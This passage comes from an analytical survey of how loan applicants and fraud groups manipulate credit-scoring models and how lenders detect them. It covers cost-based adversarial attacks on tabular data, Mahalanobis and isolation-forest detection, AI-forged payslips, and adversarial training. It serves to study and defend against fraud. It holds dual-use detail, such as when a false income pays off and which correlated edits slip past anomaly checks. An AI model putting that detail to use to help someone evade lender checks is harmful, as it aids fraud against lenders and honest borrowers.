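The habit of limiting attacks to small distances comes from research on images, where a small distance stands for a change that people can't see. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that this makes little sense for tabular data. In their example, a fraudster wants to get a $200 payment past a detector. Nobody can say whether $201 is a visible change, or how far an Android phone is from an iPhone. A fraudster who can get $2,000 through doesn't care that the change is large. They conclude that attacks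 should be limited by their cost to the attacker.

### The basic cost model

Strategic classification already works this way. It assigns a cost c(x, x′) to changing a record from x to x′. An applicant whom the lender would refuse makes the change if

value of approval > c(x, x′), and the rule f approves x′.

Applicants choose the lowest-cost change that would get them approved. In the version Ghalme and colleagues use, approval is worth 1 and refusal −1, so applicants will accept a cost of up to 2. If no change within that limit would work, they leave their records alone.

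Suppose approval is worth $2,000 to an applicant who has 640 points and needs 660. Two changes would each add the 20 points. Repaying $2,000 of card debt would cost the applicant $150, the charge for cashing in savings early. Retraining for a job that pays $20,000 more would cost $6,000. Only the repayment is worth making for this loan alone. An applicant with no savings couldn't make that repayment, and so would do neither.

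### When success is uncertain

The basic model assumes that applicants know the rule, so a change either works or doesn't. An outsider who is guessing has to weigh the odds, and one who lies also risks getting caught. For them,

expected gain = (rise in the chance of approval × value of the loan) − cost of the change − (chance of detection × penalty).

Suppose a false income would raise the chance of approval by 0.3, the loan is worth $2,000 to the applicant, and the false document costs $200. The lender detects one in ten such documents, and detection costs the applicant $5,000. The expected gain is

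0.3 × 2,000 − 200 − 0.1 × 5,000 = −$100,

so the lie doesn't pay. The numbers are invented, but they show how little it takes to reverse the result.

| Case | Gain from better odds | Cost of the change | Expected penalty | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | $600 | $200 | $500 | −$100 |
| Better knowledge of the rule (rise of 0.4) | $800 | $200 | $500 | $100 |
| Cheaper document ($50) | $600 | $50 | $500 | $50 |
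| Both, but the lender detects one in five | $800 | $50 | $1,000 | −$250 |
| Early card repayment instead of a lie | $600 | $150 | $0 | $450 |

The expected penalty is large in this example, so how often the lender detects false documents matters more than their price. Even a free document would no longer be profitable if the chance of detection rose from 10 to 12 percent. Early repayment is the most profitable option because it carries no penalty.

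Judging by the table, a broker may have more reason than a single applicant to train a surrogate model. Better knowledge of the rule turns a lie that isn't worth telling into one with an expected gain of $100, so a single applicant should pay no more than $100 for that knowledge. A broker who could use it for 200 clients might find it worth up to $20,000.

A loan is worth more to a borrower who doesn't intend to repay it. For a borrower who does, a $10,000 loan might be worth $2,000 because the alternative is a more expensive lender. A fraud group that plans to disappear gains nearly the full $10,000. With the other numbers unchanged, its expected gain is $2,300. The penalty may also be smaller for the group, because if the lender discovers that the applicant was invented, there is nobody to prosecute until investigators find whoever is behind the application.

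A larger false income is more likely to reach the cutoff but also easier to detect. If a bigger exaggeration raised the chance of approval by 40 percentage points instead of 30, but also raised the chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent, the expected loss from detection would grow from $100 to $150.

The formula shows when manipulation pays, not how people decide, since few applicants can know their chance of detection.

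### Attacks with a budget in dollars

Kireev and colleagues built an attack that takes costs into account. Starting from a genuine record, it evaluates every change to a single feature and makes the one that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. It repeats this until the decision flips or the money runs out. The attack can query the model to test changes before paying for them, whereas an outsider has to pay for a change before finding out whether it works.

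The researchers also tested an attacker who cares about profit. This attacker's budget varies from case to case, because a change is acceptable only if

gain from the record − cost of the change ≥ required profit.

They note that an attacker could subtract the expected loss from detection as well, but their experiments leave it out.

In tests on the IEEE-CIS card transactions, the researchers assumed that changing the device type costs $0.10, the email domain $0.20, and the payment card type $20. With a budget of $10, the attack succeeded in 45.3 percent of cases, averaged over three models. That budget can't cover changing the card type, so those attacks cost at most $0.30 each. A budget of $30 raised the success rate only to 56.6 percent. Merely counting changed features would treat changing the card type and changing the email domain as equal effort.

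Most of these attacks were also profitable. When the attacker had to at least break even, with the transaction amount counted as the gain, 56.2 percent of attacks succeeded. The average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model.

The other relevant dataset, HomeCredit, describes about 300,000 applicants for home loans. Of the 33 features in the models, the researchers let the attacker change 28, at these assumed costs:

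| Change | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| Email details, or the day or hour of the application | $0.10 |
| Each extra $1 of income | $1 |
| Details of a phone number | $10 |
| Ownership of a car or home | $100 |
| Education or family status | $1,000 |
| One purchase of a borrowed credit history | $10,000 |

Successful attacks on HomeCredit brought an average profit of $400,000 to $600,000. The figure is this high because it includes the whole loan as the attacker's gain, which is reasonable for someone who will never repay but not for an ordinary home buyer. A buyer to whom approval was worth $8,000 would lose money by paying $10,000 for a credit history, however large the loan.

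Some of the assumed costs are also doubtful. In the model, a dollar of extra income costs a dollar, but an applicant can state any income for free if the lender doesn't check. Kireev and colleagues also assume that each purchase of a borrowed credit history moves a score halfway to the maximum, so a score of 0.5 out of 1 would rise to 0.75 after one purchase and 0.875 after two. The scales differ, but these gains look far too large compared with the average of 6.9 points out of 100 that Avery and colleagues found. Kireev and colleagues present the costs as hypothetical, and their results are better evidence that the method works than of how much an attack on a lender would earn.

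In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) approximate effort by how far each numerical feature moves and how many features change, rather than guessing prices. Their attack needs full access to the model. It first limits every movement to a thirtieth of the feature's range. It then repeatedly freezes the feature that contributes least and tries again with the rest, until it can no longer fool the model. This cut the number of changed features by up to half. Successful attacks still changed 15 to 30 percent of the features on average, which would be four to eight of the 28 features in a Lending Club record.

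Expressing a change as a share of a feature's range doesn't show how hard the change is to make. In the raw Lending Club data, for example, a thirtieth of the range of incomes would be about $290,000 a year. Counting the features changed is more informative, because each additional feature usually means another document or account to deal with.

Changing fewer features also made the altered records more realistic. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to carry out the attack's instructions by hand on 11 real phishing websites, and got about 55 percent of them past the detector. Adding rules that software had extracted from the data did not improve on just changing as few features as possible.

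The tests covered phishing, bank marketing and income prediction but not credit scoring. Djilani and colleagues considered the method for their study of Lending Club loans but rejected it because the software that extracts the rules could not handle their datasets.

### Measuring the cost in Kenya

All these costs are assumptions. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, instead measured what it takes to get people to change behaviour that a model rewards. They worked in Kenya, where 27 percent of adults then had an outstanding loan from a phone-based lender. These lenders' apps record how applicants use their phones and turn the data into a credit score. Borrowers already respond to such scores. The researchers cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five main reasons for saving in digital accounts.

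The researchers built a similar app, and 1,557 people in Nairobi installed it. Financial regulations prevented the team from making loans, so the app paid rewards instead. In some weeks, it paid participants without requiring anything of them, so that the team could see how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one type of behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent.

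The researchers assumed that each additional action is harder than the one before. If a person changes a behaviour by n actions in a week, the cost is

½ × α × n²,

where α measures how hard that behaviour is to change. The next action then costs about α × n, so someone who earns β per action should stop when α × n reaches β. This gives

n = β ÷ α.

The researchers could therefore work out α from how strongly people responded to a payment. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, estimate α at 0.035 US cents for sending texts and 0.48 cents for making calls. At these values, a reward of one cent per action should produce about 29 more texts a week but two more calls. Sending 20 extra texts costs a person the equivalent of 7 cents in money and effort, while 20 extra calls cost 96 cents.

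Receiving calls was harder to change than making them, since it depends on other people. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages. The highest cost estimates run to billions of cents, which only means that people hardly responded to the payments.

These differences matter because an ordinary model ignores them. To predict who had a high income, the ordinary rule used the three behaviours that best matched income before anyone had a reason to change them. It added 0.625 cents to the payment for each call made, deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and added 0.065 cents for each text received. A robust rule, which accounts for how people will respond, reduced the deduction for sent texts to 0.107 cents and replaced received texts with evening texts. By the formula above, someone who knew the rule would send about 11 fewer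 texts a week under the ordinary rule and three fewer under the robust one.

### Hidden and published rules in Kenya

In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if their phone use looked like that of a high earner. Other challenges rewarded participants for looking intelligent or active. Some participants learned only the goal, while others also saw the exact formula and could use sliders to calculate how much different behaviour would earn.

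People who saw only the goal seemed to guess badly. When they tried to look like high earners, they made about seven fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, both of which lowered their payment. Those who saw the formula made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. All four changes could be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that people who know what a model is meant to detect may still not know which behaviour raises their score.

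The table shows the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error), with all the challenges combined.

| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Robust rule | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Showing participants the ordinary rule increased its error by 23 percent. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that transparency raises error by only about 8 percent if the decision-maker switches to the robust rule, but this compares the published robust rule with the hidden ordinary one. The robust rule's error rose by 13 percent when participants saw it. A lender that wanted the smallest error would have used the robust rule and kept it secret, so the price of opacity was negative here. This differs from the simulation with Prosper loans, probably because nobody in Kenya had to change their behaviour to deserve a high payment.

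The experiment is the best available evidence on the cost of changing inputs, but it differs from a real credit decision. Phone use explained only about 2 percent of the differences in income even before anyone tried to manipulate it, so the rules were weak. Each figure in the table comes from between 216 and 252 weekly results. The researchers had also discussed with participants how to change each type of behaviour, to imitate what borrowers might learn over time. Most importantly, manipulation was allowed, so the experiment measured the cost of the change but not the fear of detection. A loan may also be worth far more than $10.

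A lender could estimate such costs without an experiment by asking people. The researchers surveyed 177 people, including academics, research staff and online workers, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs, although they generally thought manipulation was easier than it was. A later survey with hypothetical questions did worse, since the answers implied nearly the same cost for every behaviour. Even so, the researchers' model predicts that using those answers would improve on the ordinary rule, with an error of $3.64 for the published income rule, compared with $3.88 for the ordinary rule and $3.59 with measured costs.

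### Who bears the cost

A lender can protect itself against manipulation by raising its standard for everyone, but honest applicants then have to do more to qualify. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Dragan and colleagues (2018) measure this effect as the social burden, which is the average minimum cost of obtaining approval among applicants who deserve it. They prove that when a stricter rule designed to resist manipulation benefits the lender, it also increases the social burden.

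The lender in the earlier example publishes a cutoff of 660 because applicants who start at 640 or above will repay and anyone can afford to gain 20 points. If approval is worth $200 and each extra point costs $10, good applicants who start at 640 to 659 must pay between $10 and $200 each, or $105 on average if their scores are evenly spread. With a cutoff of 640 they would pay nothing, but applicants who start at 620 to 639 would raise their scores enough to get loans, and the lender would lose money when they defaulted.

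The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to change their records. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* warns that disadvantaged groups can suffer disproportionately, and *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) studies groups whose costs differ. Suppose a second group pays $20 per point because its members have no savings and no relative with a good credit card account to join. They can afford only ten points, so those who start at 640 to 649 can't reach 660, although they would repay. No single cutoff is right for both groups, because lowering it to 650 would let these applicants in but would also admit applicants from the first group who start at 630 and will default.

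In the Kenyan experiment, people at the 90th percentile of manipulation ability found manipulation 2.5 times easier than people at the 10th percentile. Those who reported advanced technical skills found it about 10 percent easier than the rest.

If everyone found manipulation equally easy, it might not hurt the lender at all. Every applicant would gain the same number of points, the ranking would stay the same, and the lender could raise its cutoff. Applicants would still have spent time and money just to keep their places. Björkegren and colleagues point out that a company might accept this outcome but a government concerned with welfare might not, so their method can count what applicants spend as well as the lender's errors. In some of their simulations, manipulation even improved predictions, because the people who found it easiest were the ones the decision-maker wanted to select.

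In another simulation by Xie and colleagues, a lender that gave up a small part of its own gain discouraged manipulation and made outcomes fairer to a disadvantaged group. This is compatible with the proof by Milli and colleagues, which doesn't show that relieving the burden has to reduce the lender's gain by much.

### Whether AI has made fraud nearly free

In June 2026, Charlie Wise of TransUnion told a mortgage industry publication that AI had made fraud's "cost of entry close to nothing". TransUnion, a credit bureau, also sells fraud prevention services, so it benefits when lenders worry about fraud. But it also sees a great deal of fraud, and Wise says its customers report more attacks.

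*AI is making fraud cheaper and faster* (Sexton, 2026) presents its claim alongside numbers from TransUnion's survey of US consumers, in which 47 percent said they had been targeted with fraud in the previous three months, including 7 percent who became victims. The most common methods were deceptive emails, text messages and phone calls. These figures cover attempts that people noticed, mostly attempts to deceive consumers rather than lenders. They don't measure what an attempt cost, how often fraudulent loan applications succeed, or how either has changed. The article also links to the publication's earlier coverage of a drop in mortgage fraud in the first quarter.

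The claim is plausible for documents and messages, which AI can produce cheaply in large numbers, but less so for other parts of a fraud. Someone still has to open accounts and make payments for months before an invented person has a good credit record. A mortgage fraud may also need a cooperative broker or accountant, who will expect a share of the money.

Cheaper documents would matter most to groups that make many attempts with little chance of success. If one application in a hundred brought in $15,000, the Federal Reserve's figure for the average loss per synthetic identity, each application would bring in an average of $150. A group would lose money if each application cost $200 but would earn $130 per application if the cost fell to $20, before any penalties. The price of a false document was probably never the main deterrent for a single applicant who uses their own name and has to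 repay the loan.

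## How manipulated applications are detected

Whether a false application is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely the lender is to detect it, and different checks catch different lies. Suppose the 640-point applicant earns $60,000 a year but claims $80,000 to reach the 660 cutoff. The lender can ask four questions about the application.

| Question | How the lender checks | What would expose the false income | What the check misses |
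|---|---|---|---|
| Is the record consistent? | Tests it against rules and compares its parts | A debt-to-income ratio still based on $60,000 | False records that obey every rule |
| Is it unusual? | Measures how far it is from genuine records | An income far above that of similar applicants | Believable lies |
| Does it match an independent source? | Asks the employer, bank or tax authority | Payroll data showing $60,000 | Claims that no source can confirm |
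| Does it resemble other suspicious applications? | Looks for shared employers, brokers or documents | The same payslip under another name | People who act alone |

### Consistency

A lender can easily find impossible records by checking domain constraints. For example, a simple program can flag an application that requests 9,000 but lists the instalment for a loan of 10,000. A rule that holds for every genuine record produces few false alarms, apart from those caused by typing errors and faulty data.

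Attacks designed for images often fail such checks badly. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepFool, one such attack, changed a man's age from 80 to 18 but left his age group as "greater than 45" in a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. On census data, DeepFool's attack on a neural network changed race in 10 percent of the altered records and marital status in 17 percent.

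An attack that repairs the record as it runs, such as CAPGD, avoids most of these errors. Real applicants also seldom make them, because the lender's software calculates the instalment and the ratios. As a looser check, the lender can predict income from age, neighbourhood and credit score, and question anyone who claims much more. But similar predictions by Jiang and colleagues were too imprecise to identify individual liars, so this check would mostly flag honest people with good jobs.

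### Why a small change can stand out

An anomaly check compares a record with genuine ones. The filter for suspicious transactions in the bank contest did something similar, using a classifier trained on known attacks. For a row of numbers, a common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how features normally vary together. With two features that are a and b standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ,

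distance = √((a² − 2ρab + b²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)).

If the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, only 5 percent of genuine records have a distance above 2.45. Suppose the standard deviation is $20,000 for incomes and $5,000 for total card limits, and the correlation between the two is 0.9. The table shows two changes to the record of an applicant whose income and total card limit are both average.

| Change | Size in standard deviations | Mahalanobis distance | Flagged? |
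|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 more income | 1.50 | 3.44 | Yes |
| $40,000 more income and $10,000 more in card limits | 2.83 | 2.05 | No |

The larger change is less conspicuous because people with high incomes usually have high card limits. Capping extreme values of each feature would not help the lender here, since $30,000 above average is not extreme by itself. However, the applicant can't easily make the larger change, because the card limits come from the bureau file.

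The example uses an unusually strong correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, the distance for the false income would fall to 1.57, and the lender would not flag it. Anomaly checks therefore work best when the features an outsider can change are closely related to features they can't.

### LowProFool and later measures

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, made an early attempt to define an inconspicuous change to a loan application. They assumed that an expert pays most attention to a few features, such as income, so an attacker should change other features instead. Their attack, LowProFool, looks for the change r that minimises

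L(x + r) + λ × ‖v ⊙ r‖,

where L is small when the model makes the decision the attacker wants, v gives each feature a weight, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about being inconspicuous. If income has a weight of 0.8 and time at the current address has a weight of 0.2, moving income by one unit counts as 0.8, while moving time at the address by two units counts as only 0.4.

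The researchers tested LowProFool on neural networks trained on four credit datasets, including Lending Club loans. It fooled the networks almost 95 percent of the time on three of the datasets and 86 percent of the time on the fourth. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's when measured by ordinary distance, but smaller when measured by weighted distance.

LowProFool's weak point is how it weights features. Ballet and colleagues had no data on what underwriters look at, so they used each feature's correlation with the outcome. But an underwriter also has reason to check whatever is easy to falsify, even if it predicts default poorly. The interest rate predicts default well in Lending Club data, but the borrower doesn't need to prove it because the company set it. LowProFool also needs full access to the model. It keeps each feature within its normal range but doesn't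 enforce relationships between features.

Later work added more measures. He et al. list seven properties of an inconspicuous attack. Such an attack makes small changes to few features, keeps the record close to the normal pattern, avoids features that hardly vary between people, leaves immutable features unchanged, uses only feasible values and preserves the relationships between features. LowProFool did worst overall among three attacks that search for the smallest sufficient change. However, the test used only medical data, and none of the measures weighted features by expert attention.

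DeepFool is designed to make small changes, but on German credit data it changed the inputs to a neural network almost twice as much as a one-step attack with a fixed limit on each feature. *TabAttackBench* reports the opposite pattern on census data, where nearly all the one-step attack's records were outliers, compared with 20 to 46 percent of DeepFool's.

He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, combine success and normality in one figure:

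in-distribution success rate = attack success rate × (1 − outlier rate).

They also propose a new attack that compresses a record into a short code, alters the code and reconstructs a record from it. The aim is to produce only records that look genuine. The table shows the results for a neural network trained on German credit data.

| Attack | Success rate | Outliers | In-distribution success rate |
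|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 98.7% | 78.0% | 21.7% |
| Ten gradient steps | 89.5% | 21.3% | 70.4% |
| New attack | 9.4% | 0.0% | 9.4% |

The new attack produced no outliers but rarely succeeded. The German dataset has only 1,000 records, too few for the system to learn to reconstruct them well, and it reconstructed only 74 percent of the categories correctly. An outsider with little data would face the same problem. The gradient attacks could change each feature by up to half its range, far more than most applicants could change without being detected.

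The combined measure is flawed because it multiplies two averages. If half the altered records succeed and half are outliers, the formula gives 25 percent, but the true share of altered records that both succeed and look normal could be anything from 0 to 50 percent. The paper's definition of an outlier also seems to leave out a square root. If the researchers applied it as written, a record from the German data needed a distance of about 15.5 instead of 3.9 to count as an outlier, so the true outlier rates would be higher than reported.

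### Anomaly detectors and SHAP

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* tests how well automatic detectors catch altered records. The paper uses a loan application as an example, but its data are about Twitter users, intensive care patients and video broadcasts. The attacks targeted four kinds of tree-based model, including XGBoost and random forests.

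The researchers used two detectors, an isolation forest and an autoencoder. An isolation forest splits the data at random until each record is alone, and flags records that take unusually few splits to separate. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it. The researchers trained it on genuine records, so it tends to reconstruct strange ones badly. They flagged a record if its reconstruction error was more than two standard deviations above the average for genuine records.

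They compared each altered record only with genuine records that the model had put in the same class. A lender using this method would compare a newly approved applicant with other approved applicants. Using 90 percent of a credit limit may be common among all applicants but rare among approved ones.

The table shows the share of successful attacks that the isolation forest caught. Both detectors wrongly flagged less than 5 percent of genuine records.

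| Attack | Twitter users | Intensive care | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack, with queries | 100% | 95–97% | Up to about 25% |
| HopSkipJump, with queries | Up to about 50% | 20–30% | Under 25% |
| Surrogate, random features | 14–29% | 50–65% | Near 0% |
| Surrogate, important features | Up to 20% | Under 30% | Near 0% |

The autoencoder was generally less effective. Changes planned on a surrogate were usually harder to detect than those found through queries, especially when the attacker chose features that influenced the model's predictions. On the Twitter data, the surrogate attacks changed about seven features per record, compared with about 103 for the query attacks.

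However, the query attacks succeeded more often. On the Twitter and intensive care data, they fooled the models in at least 97 percent of cases, but needed from about 275 to more than 120,000 queries per record. The surrogate attacks that chose important features sent each altered record to the target only once. They succeeded in 20 to 86 percent of cases on the Twitter data and 16 to 49 percent on the intensive care data.

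The results show that changes that transfer from the surrogate to the target can be hard to spot. But even after detection, HopSkipJump would have got roughly 70 to 80 percent of the intensive care records through, more than any surrogate attack, so the results don't show that an outsider is better off without queries. The surrogate attacks' lower detection rates also partly reflect their design, because they penalised changes that made a record look different to the surrogate. The attacker had as much data as the target's owner, from the same source.

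The researchers also used SHAP to look for features that contributed unusually much or little to a prediction. For example, if income contributes between −10 and 25 points for genuine approved applicants, a record in which it contributes 40 is suspicious even if the income itself is plausible. They flagged any record with at least one contribution outside the range for its assigned class.

The SHAP check sometimes caught records that the other detectors missed. On the video data, it flagged 90 percent of the successful records from one surrogate attack, while the isolation forest and autoencoder flagged almost none. But on the intensive care data, it usually flagged less than 10 percent.

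Comparing records only with others in the same class usually improved the SHAP check. For a random forest on the video data, the share of HopSkipJump records that the check flagged rose from 0 to 87.6 percent. The range for one class can't be wider than the range for all records, so the narrower comparison should also flag more honest people. For the same reason, it should never catch fewer attacks, but the paper reports several cases where it did, so some of the individual figures are doubtful.

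### Most flags can be wrong

A detector that performs well in an experiment can still produce mostly false alarms, because most applications are honest. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications, of which 1 percent are manipulated. A detector that catches 80 percent of them finds 800. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 99,000 honest applications, that adds 4,950 false alarms. The share of flags that are right is

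800 ÷ (800 + 4,950) = 14 percent.

| Case | Manipulated applications flagged | Honest applications flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Detector catches all manipulation | 1,000 | 4,950 | 17% |
| Detector catches only 20% | 200 | 4,950 | 4% |
| False alarm rate of 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 5% of applications manipulated | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% |

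Reducing false alarms improves the result far more than catching the last 200 cases. Judging by the surrogate attacks on the Twitter data, a lender facing well-planned changes could probably expect results closer to the row with 20 percent detection.

The detector still helps the lender choose which applications to review. The 5,750 flagged applications include 800 manipulated ones, while a random sample of the same size would be expected to include only about 58. Refusing every flagged applicant would be a mistake, but the lender can run a second check on them. If that check is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, 640 manipulated and about 248 honest applications remain flagged, so 72 percent of the remaining flags are correct, but the lender now misses 360 manipulated applications instead of 200.

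Nobody knows the true share of manipulated applications. The Australian survey that Martin reported doesn't measure it, because its figure can include honest uses of AI.

### Checking income and bank data at the source

A lender can get information from third parties so that it doesn't have to judge whether a payslip looks genuine. With the applicant's permission, it can ask the employer or payroll company about income, get account data directly from the bank, or compare the application with tax records. Mian and Sufi made this last comparison for whole zip codes.

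People in the mortgage industry increasingly recommend verification. Sexton (2026), in *Fraudsters can now fake a loan estimate with AI, attorney warns*, quotes the lawyer Peter Idziak, who thinks verification matters more now that anyone can produce a convincing bank statement in seconds. Martin (2026), in *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny*, reports that representatives of the Australian broker groups SFG and AFG have warned brokers not to rely on documents from clients or on lenders' technology.

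The advice makes sense, but there seem to be no published measurements of how many false incomes such checks catch. The checks should work very well against an ordinary employee who overstates a salary. They work less well if the source of the income is part of the fraud. For example, a shell company could pay someone a "salary" for a few months with money that the person supplied, and the bank would truthfully confirm every deposit.

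Lenders also have to tolerate some difference between stated income and payroll records, because people change jobs, work overtime and receive bonuses. If a lender accepts any stated income within 10 percent of the payroll figure, an applicant who earns $60,000 can claim $66,000 and gain six points in the invented model. That would get someone with 655 points past the cutoff, but not someone with 640.

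### Forged documents

When lenders rely on documents from the applicant, they can check how each one looks, whether its contents agree with the rest of the application, and whether the file contains clues to its origin. A PDF can contain traces of the software that produced it and of later edits. These traces can help expose an altered payslip that supposedly came straight from a payroll system, but an applicant can remove most of them by printing and scanning the page.

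Richard Atkinson, Experian's head of fraud and identity for Australia and New Zealand, said in August 2026 that finding AI-generated payslips and bank statements through manual review was "nearing on impossible". *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect* (Tchetchenian, 2026) omits manual review from its headline, which makes the claim sound broader than it was. Atkinson linked the improvement in forged documents to an image generator released in November 2025. Experian sells fraud prevention services, so it gains if lenders lose confidence in manual checks.

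In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a rare test of whether reviewers notice altered documents. They took 47 of one researcher's genuine financial documents, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI agents replaced the owner's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious applicants, but left all amounts, dates and balances unchanged. Three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing each reviewed one applicant's documents without being told of the changes.

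The reviewers gave 132 judgements, each on one file. They marked the file as clear in 115 and raised concerns in 17, but correctly identified an edit in only 14, or 10.6 percent of all judgements. All 14 involved account or taxpayer numbers that didn't match. Reviewers also complained about inconsistent backgrounds and cropped transactions, but the genuine documents had these too.

| Mismatched identifying numbers | Files reviewed | Correct concerns |
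|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

This supports Atkinson's view that people can't recognise a good forgery by its appearance. The researchers knew that their editing had left mismatches, which affected 101 of the 132 files, so an inexpensive program that compared every number might have flagged many more than 14. It would also flag some honest applicants, since people can have several accounts, and a more careful forger would leave fewer mismatches for it to find.

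The study is too small to estimate how well the profession performs. Each reviewer earned only $25 or $30 for the whole task, and Ren and colleagues didn't record how long the reviewers spent on it. The reviewers saw no genuine files, so the study can't measure false alarms. The work also comes from Scam.ai, which has an interest in fraud detection. Most importantly for credit scoring, the forgeries changed the applicant's identity, not their income. A false salary could create other contradictions, such as tax deductions that are too low or deposits that don't match the payslip.

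Software that detects AI-generated images may miss edited PDFs, because the AI agents changed only some of the text and kept the original fonts and layout. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) introduces a dataset for developing detectors of AI-generated document images. A lender can't assume that a detector tested on one kind of forgery works on the other.

### Links between applications

Some frauds become visible only when a lender compares applications. A claim to earn $80,000 at a company with five staff may look plausible in one application, but it becomes suspicious when 30 applicants make it. Lenders can look for shared phone numbers, addresses, accountants and brokers, or for documents with identical contents.

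This check could have caught the forgeries by Ren and colleagues. The bank statements for all three fictitious applicants were based on the same originals, so they listed the same transactions on the same days and the same balances to the cent. Each reviewer saw only one applicant, so none could notice the duplication.

Comparing applications across lenders is more effective than comparing them within one lender, because a group can spread its applications among several. If 30 false applications go to ten banks, each bank may see only three. AUSTRAC's Operation Claw, which combined data from ten banks, is good evidence that network checks can uncover organised fraud, but its detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many groups it missed.

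A link between applications does not prove fraud. If 1 percent of all applications look suspicious, an honest broker who submits 1,000 will have about ten suspicious ones. A broker with five suspicious applications out of 20 deserves more attention, although the count is lower. Network checks also do little to catch a single applicant who exaggerates their own salary, because there is no second application to compare with the first.

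### Manipulation that leaves nothing to detect

An applicant who repays $2,000 of card debt before applying passes every check, whatever they plan to do next. The application is truthful, the record is consistent and ordinary, the card company confirms the balance, and the applicant has no connection to anyone suspicious.

Other false statements are hard to check. Nobody keeps an independent record of why a person wants a loan, so someone who intends to gamble the money can write "home improvements" if that answer raises their score. The application may then be identical to an honest one, so the lender cannot detect the lie by analysing it. Checking how the borrower spends the money could reveal the lie, but only after the lender has paid out.

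If the borrower then stops paying, the lender usually records an ordinary default, as it often does with invented borrowers. People also default because they lose jobs, fall ill or borrow too much, so a missed payment doesn't show whether the stated income was true.

Undetected lies also affect the next model trained on the lender's records. Suppose 1,000 borrowers state an income of $80,000. Of these, 900 are telling the truth and 5 percent of them default, while the other 100 are lying and 15 percent default. The lender sees 45 + 15 = 60 defaults and concludes that people earning $80,000 have a 6 percent risk of default, so the honest borrowers may pay more for their loans. The same records label all 100 liars as genuine applicants, whether they repaid or defaulted, so a fraud detector trained on them may become worse at catching the next people who tell the same lie.

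## How lenders make models harder to manipulate

A lender that can't tell whether an applicant's income is false can still build a model that false incomes affect less. It can train the model on manipulated records, or change which inputs the model uses and how it uses them. Researchers have measured the effects of the first method much more thoroughly than those of the second.

### Training on manipulated records

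Ordinary training looks for the model settings, θ, that give the smallest average error on past loans. Adversarial training looks for the settings that give the smallest error after an attacker has done the most damage possible to each record:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in Δ(x) of L(h(x + δ; θ), y) ].

Here L is the model's error, y is the loan's actual outcome, and Δ(x) is the set of changes open to the attacker. The attacker chooses the change that maximizes the error, and the lender adjusts the model to minimize that maximum. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large neural network, so researchers alternate between the two steps. They attack the current model, keep the correct labels on the altered records, adjust the model to classify those records correctly, and attack again.

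In one round, the invented lender starts with a past borrower who had an income of $60,000, scored 640 and defaulted. The attack can only raise income, by up to $20,000, so it adds the full amount, which lifts the score to the cutoff of 660. The lender adds the altered record to its training data, still labelled as a default. After many such additions, the data contain more defaulters who appear to earn $80,000, so income predicts repayment less well. The retrained model might give half a point for every $1,000 of income instead of a full point. If the original record still scores 640, the same lie now adds only 10 points and the lender refuses the loan.

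The drawback is that an otherwise identical applicant who really earns $80,000 also gets 650 points. The model receives the same numbers for both people, so it can't score them differently. Training on altered card balances has a similar effect, because the model learns to add fewer points for repaying debt, even when the repayment makes a borrower safer.

For a model that adds up points, adversarial training works like a penalty on the weights of features that applicants can change, because those weights determine how far an attack can move the score.

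### Results against direct attacks

Zeng and colleagues trained a neural network on Lending Club loans that CAPGD had altered, then attacked it with the same method and the same limit on the size of the changes. The attack recalculated the instalment and left immutable features unchanged. PR-AUC under attack was 0.105 for the ordinary network and 0.316 for the adversarially trained one. The gains were smaller on online card transactions (from 0.412 to 0.453) and simulated transactions (from 0.501 to 0.577).

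The loan result is surprisingly good, since the ordinary network scored only 0.308 without any attack. Training may have improved the network's predictions in general. It may also have made the network's gradients less useful to the attack without making the network much safer. A search such as MOEVA, which doesn't use gradients, could help distinguish these explanations, but Zeng and colleagues leave that for future work.

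They also tested z-score clipping, which replaces any value more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit. PR-AUC on the loans stayed at 0.105. This is unsurprising, because the attack moved each numerical feature by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. In the Lending Club data that the Twente researchers used, the average income is about $74,000 and the standard deviation about $62,000, so clipping would only change incomes above roughly $259,000. It would not change the income of an applicant who claims $80,000 instead of $60,000. On both sets of card transactions, clipping made the results worse.

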